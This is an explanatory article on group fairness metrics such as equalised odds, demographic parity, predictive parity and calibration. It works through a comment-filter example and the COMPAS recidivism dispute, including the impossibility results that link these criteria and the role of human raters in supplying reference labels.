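# Equalised odds and other group fairness metrics alongside human ratings in AI evaluation

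## What the metrics measure and where human ratings enter

Group fairness metrics compare how an AI system treats different groups of people. Evaluators apply them to systems that classify people or things, such as software that scores loan applicants, reads medical scans or removes abusive comments, and more recently to language models that make decisions of this kind. The best known is equalised odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed as a test for discrimination in trained prediction systems. A system passes when its error rates are the same in every group.

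Evaluators need a set of correct answers to count a system's errors. For some tasks, later events provide them, as when a borrower repays a loan or defaults. For many others no such record exists, so evaluators ask people instead. They draw a sample of the items the system handled and have raters label each one against written criteria, such as whether a comment breaks the rules. This labelling is called human annotation. Evaluators then compare the system's decisions with the labels and calculate the error rates for each group. The answer an evaluation treats as correct for an item is its reference label, whether it came from raters, an expert or a recorded outcome.

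In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) set out a framework from Google DeepMind for testing systems that generate text, images or sound. They explain that evaluators treat human annotation as the ground truth for most kinds of harm, because whether an output is offensive or misleading is a matter of human judgement. In a footnote, they list exceptions such as privacy, where an algorithm can measure how much a model has memorised. They add that evaluators often consider human annotation alongside basic metrics such as equalised odds. The footnote does not cover how the two fit together, which takes some arithmetic to show.

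### Counting errors against labels

For example, a filter might flag comments for removal from a website. Each comment in the sample has a decision from the filter and a reference label from the raters, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Raters: violating | Raters: not violating |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the comment | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Filter leaves it up | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

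"Positive" means only that the item has the property the system looks for, and that property may be a bad one. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give the example of a parolee who commits a new crime. The harm an error does therefore depends on the use. A false positive from the comment filter blocks someone who broke no rule. In lending, where the positive case is usually a borrower who repays, a false positive leads to a loan that ends in default.

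Now suppose that two groups of users, A and B, each write 1,000 comments, and that raters label 300 of group A's comments and 100 of group B's as violating. In both groups the filter catches 80% of the violating comments and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | count | 240 | 80 |
| False negatives | count | 60 | 20 |
| False positives | count | 70 | 90 |
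| True negatives | count | 630 | 810 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 30% | 10% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 31% | 17% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 77% | 47% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose reference label is positive. The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of violating comments that the filter catches, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged comments that the raters agree are violating.

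That change of denominator explains how the two groups can have equal rates in one row and unequal rates in another. The filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments in each group. But group B has 900 harmless comments, so the filter makes 90 wrong flags there and only 80 right ones. More than half of the comments removed from group B therefore broke no rule, compared with fewer than a quarter of those removed from group A.

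### What has to be equal

The standard criteria differ in which of these rates must match. In the usual notation, Y is the reference label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ is the system's decision and G is the group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is the probability that the system marks an item positive, given that the item is in group A and its reference label is positive.

**Demographic parity** holds when the system marks the same share of every group positive:

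P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Y does not appear in the formula. The comment filter fails, with 31% against 17%.

Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, make two arguments against demographic parity. The first is that equal shares do not ensure fair treatment. A lender could satisfy the criterion by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without ill will when developers have little training data on one of the groups. In the comment case, a cruder filter might flag 200 comments from each group. All 200 from group A are violating comments, but the filter classifies group B's comments poorly and picks from them at random, so it flags about 20 violating comments and 180 harmless ones. It still satisfies demographic parity exactly.

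Their other argument is that demographic parity can make a system less useful, because it rules out a perfect one where the property really is more common in one group. A filter that agreed with the raters on every comment would flag 30% of group A's comments and 10% of group B's. To equalise the shares, the platform would have to leave up violating comments from A, remove harmless ones from B, or both. Whatever common share it chose, it would make at least 200 mistakes in the 2,000 comments.

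Both arguments assume that Y can be trusted, and they weaken where there is reason to doubt it. *Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide to the open-source Python toolkit Fairlearn, suggests demographic parity for data with known biases. Demographic parity may also fit where the data are accurate but reflect an unjust situation, as when heavy policing of a district produces high crime figures that are then used to justify more policing. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

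Comparing shares alone can also mislead about where a difference arises. Fairlearn cites a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, in which men were more likely than women to be admitted. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. When the 85 departments were examined separately, only four showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men.

**Equalised odds** compares like with like by looking separately at the items with a positive label and the items with a negative one. Hardt and colleagues define it as independence of Ŷ and the group, conditional on Y. In plain words, once an observer knows an item's reference label, learning the group gives no further help in guessing what the system will do. For yes-or-no decisions this comes down to two equations, one for y = 1 and one for y = 0:

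P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

When y = 1, the equation requires the groups to have equal true positive rates, and when y = 0, equal false positive rates. The comment filter meets both requirements, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. Chouldechova calls the same condition "error rate balance", which describes it better, since "odds" in statistics normally means the ratio of a probability to its complement and the equation contains no such ratio.

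A system that predicts perfectly satisfies equalised odds whatever the base rates, and Hardt and colleagues count this as the metric's main advantage over demographic parity. They also argue that equalised odds rightly makes the system's owner bear the loss from poor prediction. Suppose a system predicts well for the majority and badly for a minority. If the owner cannot improve the minority's error rates, they can equalise only by doing worse on the majority, and so they lose accuracy until they collect better data. Hardt and colleagues' paper shows how to equalise error rates after training, using only the system's output, the group and the labels, by setting a different cut-off for each group and sometimes adding a random element.

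Satisfying equalised odds doesn't prove that a system is good, however. A filter that flags nothing has true and false positive rates of 0% in every group, so it satisfies both equalised odds and demographic parity. A deeper limit, which Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, is that their test uses only the joint statistics of labels, decisions and groups. Two systems with the same statistics will therefore get the same result, even if one makes its decisions in an objectionable way and the other does not.

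**Equal opportunity** keeps only the equation for y = 1, so true positive rates must match across groups but false positive rates may differ. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where the positive label marks a deserving candidate. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The relaxation suits uses in which a missed positive does far more harm than a false one. It is a poor fit for comment moderation because it lets the filter wrongly block comments from some groups more often than from others.

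*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) shows why evaluators like this pair of criteria. The paper studies language models that reason in writing before reaching a decision, and a second model trained to suppress biased reasoning. If a model treats a career break for childcare as a sign of low competence, for example, it will turn down qualified women more often than qualified men, which appears directly as a gap in true positive rates. On one of its tasks, a choice among four classes, the paper reports only the true positive rate, on the ground that a false positive rate does not apply. The 2016 definition does extend to such tasks, but it is more demanding there, because for every correct answer the distribution of the system's answers must be the same in each group.

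**Predictive parity** turns the condition round. It starts from the system's decision and looks at the label, so that precision must match:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The comment filter fails this test badly, with a precision of 77% for one group and 47% for the other. A separate threshold for each group might equalise the two precisions, but the error rates would then differ. When the groups have different base rates, a filter that catches some violating comments and wrongly flags some harmless ones cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision. This conflict became public in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Some writers use the same name for a stricter metric, which Garg and colleagues note also requires negative labels to be equally reliable in every group.

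**Calibration within groups** applies to scores and does not depend on a decision threshold. Many systems give each item a score between 0 and 1, then mark it positive if the score exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the comment filter would remove fewer harmless comments and miss more violating ones, so every error rate quoted so far is for one particular threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups to mean that, for every score v, a fraction v of the people in each group who receive that score should turn out positive.

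P(Y = 1 | S = v, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = v, G = B) = v

Under the calibration condition of Kleinberg and colleagues, about 70% of the comments that score 0.7 should be violating in each group. Chouldechova uses a looser version, which requires only that the percentage be the same in both groups. If 60% of the comments that score 0.7 were violating in both groups, her version would hold and theirs would not. Changing the score of those comments to 0.6 would fix the mismatch.

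Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a system can satisfy the first and fail the second. Suppose a filter flags every comment that scores 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Group A has 100 comments at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6, which gives 90 + 30 = 120 violating comments among 150 flags, a precision of 80%. Group B has 50 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, which gives 45 + 60 = 105 violating comments among 150 flags, a precision of 70%. Group B's precision is lower because more of its flags are near the threshold, even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

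### Turning a gap into one number

Real systems rarely have exactly equal rates across groups, so evaluators report how far apart the rates are. For a single rate, they use a difference or a ratio. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest, or divides the lowest by the highest, so both measures work for any number of groups. The comment filter's flag rates have a difference of 14 percentage points and a ratio of 17/31, or 0.55.

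The ratio can be compared with the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's counts as initial evidence of discrimination. Fairness papers often borrow this threshold for other uses, but Fairlearn's guide states that it has no validity outside federal employment law. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. The filter leaves up 69% of group A's comments and 83% of group B's, which gives a ratio of 0.83. That passes the threshold, whereas the ratio of 0.55 for removed comments does not. The filter's decisions are the same in both calculations, and the difference stays at 14 points.

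The gap and the ratio between groups can disagree in real audits. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports both, with confidence intervals, for several public datasets. On HMDA, a set of US mortgage records, the racial gap in the share marked positive is 9.4 points and the ratio is 0.90, well above four fifths. A diabetes dataset has a smaller gap, 4.6 points, but a much lower ratio, 0.58. These figures imply shares of roughly 94% and 85% in the mortgage data and 11% and 6% in the diabetes data. The same gap gives a lower ratio when the shares are small. If the audit had instead compared the shares of mortgage cases marked negative, about 6% and 15%, the ratio would have been near 0.4.

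Equalised odds needs another step, because it involves two gaps. Garg and colleagues have a small worked case that will serve, with 60 loan applicants in an orange group and 40 in a blue one. The true positive rates are 70% for orange and 40% for blue, and the false positive rates are 40% and 20% (the paper's running text swaps these last two, but its table of counts settles the matter). There are three common ways to make one figure out of this:

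- **Largest gap.** Fairlearn takes the bigger of the two differences by default, here the 30 points between the true positive rates. yardstick's *Equalized odds*, from a package for the R language, works in the same way.
- **Mean of the absolute gaps.** Fairlearn offers this as an option, and AIF360, another open-source toolkit, has it under the name "average odds error". The result is (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points.
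- **Average odds difference.** AIF360 also has a signed version, which subtracts the privileged group's rates from the other group's and averages the results. With orange as the privileged group it gives (−30 − 20) / 2 = −25 points, and the minus sign shows that blue applicants receive fewer positive decisions.

The signed version is seriously flawed as a test of equalised odds because, as a Fairlearn contributor noted in a GitHub discussion, the two differences can have opposite signs and cancel out. For example, a filter might catch 80% of group A's violating comments and 60% of group B's, and wrongly flag 10% of A's harmless comments and 30% of B's. It serves group B worse on both counts, but its average odds difference is (−20 + 20) / 2 = 0. According to the AIF360 documentation, a value of 0 indicates equality of odds. The other two summaries both give 20 points for this filter.

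The name of a metric does not reliably show which calculation a paper used. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports an "equalized odds difference" for each class of post, but its formula contains only the true positive rates, which for any single class gives the equal opportunity gap. The groups in that study are social media platforms, not groups of people. The abbreviation "EO" can mean either equalised odds or equal opportunity, so readers have to check the formula.

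Sampling error matters more for error rates than for demographic parity, because each error rate is calculated from only part of the sample. In the comment example, the true positive rate for group B is based on 100 comments, so chance alone could move it by about eight points in either direction, and the gap between the two groups by about nine. The false positive rates are based on 700 and 900 comments, so chance could move the gap between them by about three points. In the mortgage audit, the 95% interval for the racial gap in shares runs from 8 to 14 points, while the interval for the "EO gap" runs from 8 to 34. A largest-minus-smallest gap can never be negative, so with several small groups some gap will appear even in a system that treats them all alike. Reducing the sampling error requires more labelled items from the smaller group, especially positive ones, which the raters have to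 find and judge one at a time.

### Where people enter

Raters may supply the reference labels, the group labels or a rating of the output, and an error in each has a different effect. Errors in the reference labels are the only ones that affect some of the metrics but not others.

| Metric | Needs reference labels? | Needs group labels? | Comment filter, A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | 31% against 17% |
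| Equal opportunity | Yes, positive items only | Yes | 80% against 80% |
| Equalised odds | Yes | Yes | 80% and 10% in both |
| Predictive parity | Yes, for items marked positive | Yes | 77% against 47% |
| Calibration within groups | Yes, across all scores | Yes | Needs scores |

**Reference labels.** Every metric except demographic parity depends on Y, and the formulas are the same whether Y is a blood test result or a crowdworker's opinion. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, distinguish outcomes that can be observed from those that a person infers. In their example of college admission, a label recording whether a past applicant got in is an admissions officer's decision and includes any prejudice behind it. A label recording whether the student later graduated with high marks is an observation, but it takes years to obtain and exists only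 for admitted students. A model that reproduces the officers' decisions could satisfy equalised odds on the first label and fail on the second.

Comments and chatbot answers seldom have a later outcome to check against, so raters judge each output against a rulebook or content policy, and evaluators commonly merge several people's labels into one. Weidinger and colleagues point out that raters' backgrounds can significantly change their ratings, that rater pools are rarely representative of the wider population, and that merging labels can erase the views of a minority of raters. They add that annotation by targeted experts is relatively rare. The two-by-two table shows none of this. If the raters are harsher on group A's way of writing, some of A's 300 "violating" comments are harmless, and each one the filter flags still counts as a true positive.

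Comparing groups also requires knowing who is in each group. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for the British public sector, warn that data on protected attributes such as race or religion may often be unavailable or unreliable, and that identifying these attributes can introduce bias. An evaluator also has to choose whose group counts. Comments passing through a filter could be grouped by their author or by the people they mention, and the same comments would then be grouped differently.

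A generated face has no demographic record, so its attributes have to be labelled from the image. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for making text-to-image systems produce fairer results, uses a demographic-parity style of measure over image attributes, such as whether someone wears eyeglasses. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, assigned the attributes. To check its labels, two annotators from the lab independently labelled 600 images without knowing which version of the system had made each one or how CLIP had classified it, and they could mark an image as uncertain. GPT-4o agreed with their labels and then labelled about 1,600 images in each test condition, so that the parity gap could be recomputed with different classifiers. The annotators only assigned images to categories, since this measure doesn't require anyone to judge whether an image is right or wrong. But labelling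 errors that leaned one way would shift the gap, just as a change in the image generator would.

Some systems make no decision that could count as a true or false positive, so evaluators may compare human ratings of their output instead. If a chatbot answers letters from two groups of customers, raters may score each reply for helpfulness, and the evaluator compares the average score, or the share of replies rated acceptable, between the groups. This resembles demographic parity, with the rater's verdict in place of the system's decision, and it needs no reference label beyond the rating. However, a gap may arise because the replies to one group were worse or because the raters judged that group's conversations more severely. To distinguish between these explanations, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as ratings from a second pool of raters or ratings of the same replies with the customer's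 group concealed.

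## COMPAS: two fairness tests that cannot both be passed

Some US courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

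No rater supplies the reference labels here. The evaluator waits two years and looks up whether police arrested the defendant again.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article arguing that COMPAS scores were biased against black defendants. It set out its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 matches at random and found that 3.75% were wrong. They counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, apart from minor matters such as traffic tickets. They chose two years because Northpointe's guide describes the score as a prediction over that period.

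To compare error rates, they used data on 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up and treated a medium or high score as a positive ("higher risk") prediction. The counts for the two largest racial groups are below.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
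| Low risk, no new arrest (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share marked higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, the false positive rate for black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants. Black defendants' longer criminal records explain some of the gap but not all of it. Chouldechova found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness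 of the charge.

Northpointe replied by citing a different row of the table, the share of defendants marked higher risk who were arrested again. That share was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is close to predictive parity. The label meant about the same thing for both groups and was, if anything, slightly more reliable for black defendants. Northpointe dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", since a judge who sees a score doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend. It also argued that unbiased scoring naturally produces unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores.

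The 45% and 23% are the shares of black and white defendants with no new arrest who were marked higher risk. ProPublica's answer to Northpointe at one point described them as shares of the higher-risk defendants whom the score had misclassified. Among defendants marked higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, as Northpointe had argued.

### The identity that links the two tests

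Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly marks TPR × pN of them positive and wrongly marks FPR × (1 − p)N. Precision fixes the ratio between wrong and right flags at (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − precision) / precision

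and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The identity holds for any yes-or-no system and any group. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two terms are the same for both, so their false positive rates can match only if p is also the same.

In the comment filter example, the base rate was 30% for group A and 10% for group B. Suppose the platform wanted 77% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups. The filter already achieves both for group A, with a false positive rate of 10%. For group B, the identity gives a false positive rate of 0.111 × 0.292 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The filter would have to cut its wrong flags on B's 900 harmless comments from 90 to about 23, while still flagging 10% of A's harmless comments. It could not reach 77% precision for B with a false positive rate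 of 10%, because even if it caught all 100 of B's violating comments, the 90 wrong flags would limit precision to 53%.

For the Broward defendants, p / (1 − p) is 1.06 for the black group and 0.65 for the white group, a ratio of 1.63. Any tool with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups would therefore have a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the black defendants who were arrested again but only 52% of the white ones.

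Northpointe was right that unequal base rates make some imbalance unavoidable, but base rates do not determine where the imbalance falls. Chouldechova calculated that if precision for black defendants matched the white figure of 59% and their false positive rate fell to the white rate, their false negative rate would have to rise to about 70%. The tool would then miss most of the black defendants who were later arrested again.

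The other option is to let precision differ between the groups. If COMPAS had had the white group's error rates for black defendants too, it would have satisfied equalised odds, but by the identity its precision would have been 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if the same score stands for different risks in two groups, a judge has an incentive to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race.

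Equalised odds would also have narrowed the gap in the share of people marked higher risk. McNamara (2019) proved in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* that under equalised odds this gap equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the comment filter, that is 20 points × 0.7, or the 14 points found earlier. If both groups had the white group's error rates, the Broward gap would be about 3.5 points. COMPAS's actual gap was 24 points, twice the 12-point gap in new arrests. ProPublica made a similar complaint in its answer to Northpointe, saying that COMPAS marked 59% of black defendants higher risk when 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did.

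### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once someone has chosen a threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered calibration within groups together with two balance conditions. Balance for the positive class requires people with a positive label to have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people with a negative label. These correspond to equal true and false positive rates, but for a score with no threshold. They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

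The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 30% and 10%, that means x = 0.43(1 − y) and also x = 0.11(1 − y). Both can be true only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means that every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. If y were 0.7 in both groups, the harmless comments would average 0.13 in group A and 0.03 in group B.

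Equal base rates remove the conflict because the two equations become the same. One way to satisfy all three conditions is then to give everyone the shared base rate as their score, though this doesn't distinguish one person from another. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as much as to software.

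### How much a tolerance helps

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of the theorem. If the three conditions hold to within a small error ε, the data must be close to allowing perfect prediction or close to having equal base rates, and the permitted distance from these cases shrinks to zero as ε does. Relaxing the conditions very slightly therefore doesn't avoid the conflict, but the theorem doesn't establish what happens at a tolerance of five percentage points.

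In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a solver to count the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in two groups. When the groups had to match exactly on all three measures, there were 3,640 combinations on their grid, all with equal base rates. When each measure could differ by up to ten points, there were 199,314. With a five-point tolerance, they found many combinations wherever the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and they describe base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points as common in practice.

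The Broward base rates are 12 points apart, but a tool could still pass both tests if gaps of up to five points were allowed. For example, it could have precision of 65% for black defendants and 60% for white ones, true positive rates of 50% and 55%, and false positive rates of about 29% and 24%. However, it would miss half of the black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, compared with 28% for COMPAS. The identity also doesn't establish whether anyone could build such a tool from the information available.

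The same limit applies to the experiments that Bell and colleagues ran on five real datasets, which did not include COMPAS. For each task, they asked whether a model could select a set of people while keeping all three rates within tolerance and losing no precision. They picked these sets with the outcomes already known. That proves the sets exist, but a working model has to find them from features alone, before the outcomes happen.

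Their results varied a good deal. For predicting employment from US survey data, sets existed at every list size, whether the groups were defined by race or by sex. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones. They also found none for the Ukrainian-language exam by sex, although the base rates there, 4% and 11%, are much closer. The identity explains this because it contains the odds, p / (1 − p), which can differ greatly between groups with low base rates even when those rates are only a few points apart. Here the odds are 2.7 times as high for one sex as for the other, a larger ratio than in Broward.

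Other researchers have looked for compromises. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) keeps calibration and equalises only one error cost across groups. When this is possible at all, it works by randomly withholding predictive information about some people, and equalising one error rate widens the gap in the other. According to the paper, that is perhaps tolerable when predicting income but highly problematic in criminal justice. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) adjusts a model's outputs after training to reduce violations of several criteria at once. Its experiments suggest that the trade-off can be negligible in practice, though precision gaps improved the least consistently.

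*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who show that scores can be calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have exactly equal error rates. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg's theorem, because the average scores of positives and negatives can still differ between groups, or Chouldechova's identity, because precision can differ too. A judge who saw the scores would find them equally trustworthy for both groups, but a judge who saw only the label "higher risk" would not find that label equally trustworthy.

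All of these results concern outcomes with two values. When the outcome is a quantity, such as a cost or an income, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives one condition under which the conflict disappears and another under which it remains.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, raise a different problem, which remains even when base rates are equal. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some function of the data in two groups. Because a finite list of averages can match while the underlying distributions differ, they prove that a system can pass every criterion on any finite list and still fail another. The result relies on a strict standard, since it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. The problem can also be small in practice. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after accounting for the two most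 informative criteria was too small to measure. Smola and Smola chose those two criteria mathematically, not from the usual list.

### People predicting the same cases

If the conflict comes from base rates and imperfect prediction, people who make predictions should run into it too. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's 7,214 and briefly described each one's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They then recruited 400 paid online participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the researchers took the majority answer as the group's prediction.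 They repeated the study with 400 new participants and added race to the descriptions.

| On the same 1,000 defendants | Accuracy | False positive rate, black / white | False negative rate, black / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of participants, race not shown | 67.0% | 37.1% / 27.2% | 29.2% / 40.3% |
| Majority of participants, race shown | 66.5% | 40.0% / 26.2% | 30.1% / 42.1% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 40.4% / 25.4% | 30.9% / 47.9% |

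The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, and their errors showed a similar racial disparity. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants was 10 points when participants did not know the defendant's race, 14 when they did, and 15 for COMPAS. Participants who saw only age, sex and criminal record therefore reproduced most of the disparity that ProPublica had objected to, which shows that it can arise without a hidden flaw in COMPAS. The disparity is not necessarily harmless, because criminal records depend on whom police stop and arrest.

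In *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the study had no independent validation sample and that it described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those questions concern a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. Neither objection affects the comparison of error rates on the 1,000 cases. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem raised a more important reservation in 2020. They got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets, especially when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get feedback that quickly.

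### What an arrest record measures

The analysis so far uses new arrests to measure reoffending, but a court wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. Chouldechova points to FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people labelled "did not reoffend" may have done so without being caught. An arrest can also be mistaken. Defendants held in jail have less opportunity to commit a crime that leads to an arrest, and the county uses the score to help decide who is held.

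Missed crimes matter more to a comparison between groups when police miss them at different rates. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, each with 400 who reoffend, and it marks 70% of the reoffenders and 30% of the others as higher risk. It marks 280 reoffenders and 180 others in each group, so its true precision is 61% in both. If police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in a heavily policed group and 50% in a lightly policed one, regardless of their scores, precision measured against arrests is 49% in the heavily policed group and 30% in the other. The false positive rates are 35% and 40%, and only the true positive rate is still equal, at 70%.

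A developer who trusted those arrest records would conclude that the score understated the heavily policed group's risk and would raise that group's scores. If Broward's police were more likely to catch black reoffenders than white ones, COMPAS would have the same fault. Its higher-risk label would be less reliable for black defendants, despite the near-equal precision Northpointe reported. The arrest records can't show whether the police did this. McNamara found that equalised odds makes the predicted gap between groups smaller than the recorded one. That is a drawback if the recorded gap is real, but may be an advantage if policing inflated it.

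The records ProPublica used also contained a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year cut-off removed people whose follow-up was too short only if they had no new arrest, when it should have removed them all. With the correction, the base rate for all defendants falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its main finding, barely change, because each is calculated within one class of outcome and the error changed the relative sizes of the classes. If those rates stay the same, the identity implies that precision for all defendants together falls from 61% to about 52%.

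### Which criterion fairness requires

The mathematics shows that we must choose between the two tests, but not which one to choose. The argument for comparing error rates takes the defendant's perspective. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued that due process exists to protect people from false accusation, so a 40% error rate that falls more heavily on a subordinated group is unacceptable.

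Chouldechova shows how the gap in false positive rates can lengthen sentences. If a court gave every higher-risk defendant the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest, the average difference in sentence between the groups, for people who do not reoffend, would be the length of the range multiplied by that gap. With a range from no jail to 12 months, ProPublica's figures would give black defendants with no new arrest an average of 2.6 months more than white ones. Among defendants with a new arrest, black defendants would get an average of 2.4 months more, because COMPAS gave a smaller share of them a low score. This assumes that a high score leads to punishment. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and there a false positive may be a benefit.

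The law professor Deborah Hellman gave the argument a philosophical form in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). In her view, equal predictive accuracy is a poor measure of fairness because it concerns what an official should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how the official treats people. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. This ratio reflects how much weight a decision-maker gives each kind of mistake, so if it differs between groups, their interests may not be counting equally. In Broward, COMPAS wrongly gave a higher-risk score to 805 black defendants and wrongly gave a low score to 532. For white defendants the figures were 349 and 461, so its mistakes were more often harsh for black defendants and more often lenient for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness,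 not as unfair in itself.

One reply is that COMPAS used the same cut-off for everyone, so mistakes were given the same weight for every race. The error rates differed because the groups' scores were distributed differently. Error rates also combine easy and hard cases, so they can differ between groups even when the tool treats every borderline case alike.

The philosopher Brian Hedden took this kind of objection furthest in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people assigned to two rooms, where each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the marking and predicts heads when the chance is above half. It makes perfect use of the only relevant information and ignores which room the person is in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

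For example, half the coins in one room could have a 90% chance of heads and half a 10% chance, while in the other room half have 60% and half have 40%. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. In the first room the true positive rate is 90%, the false positive rate is 10% and precision is 90%. In the second they are 60%, 40% and 60%. The predictor fails equalised odds and predictive parity, but the marked chances are calibrated in both rooms. Hedden concludes that, of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fairness.

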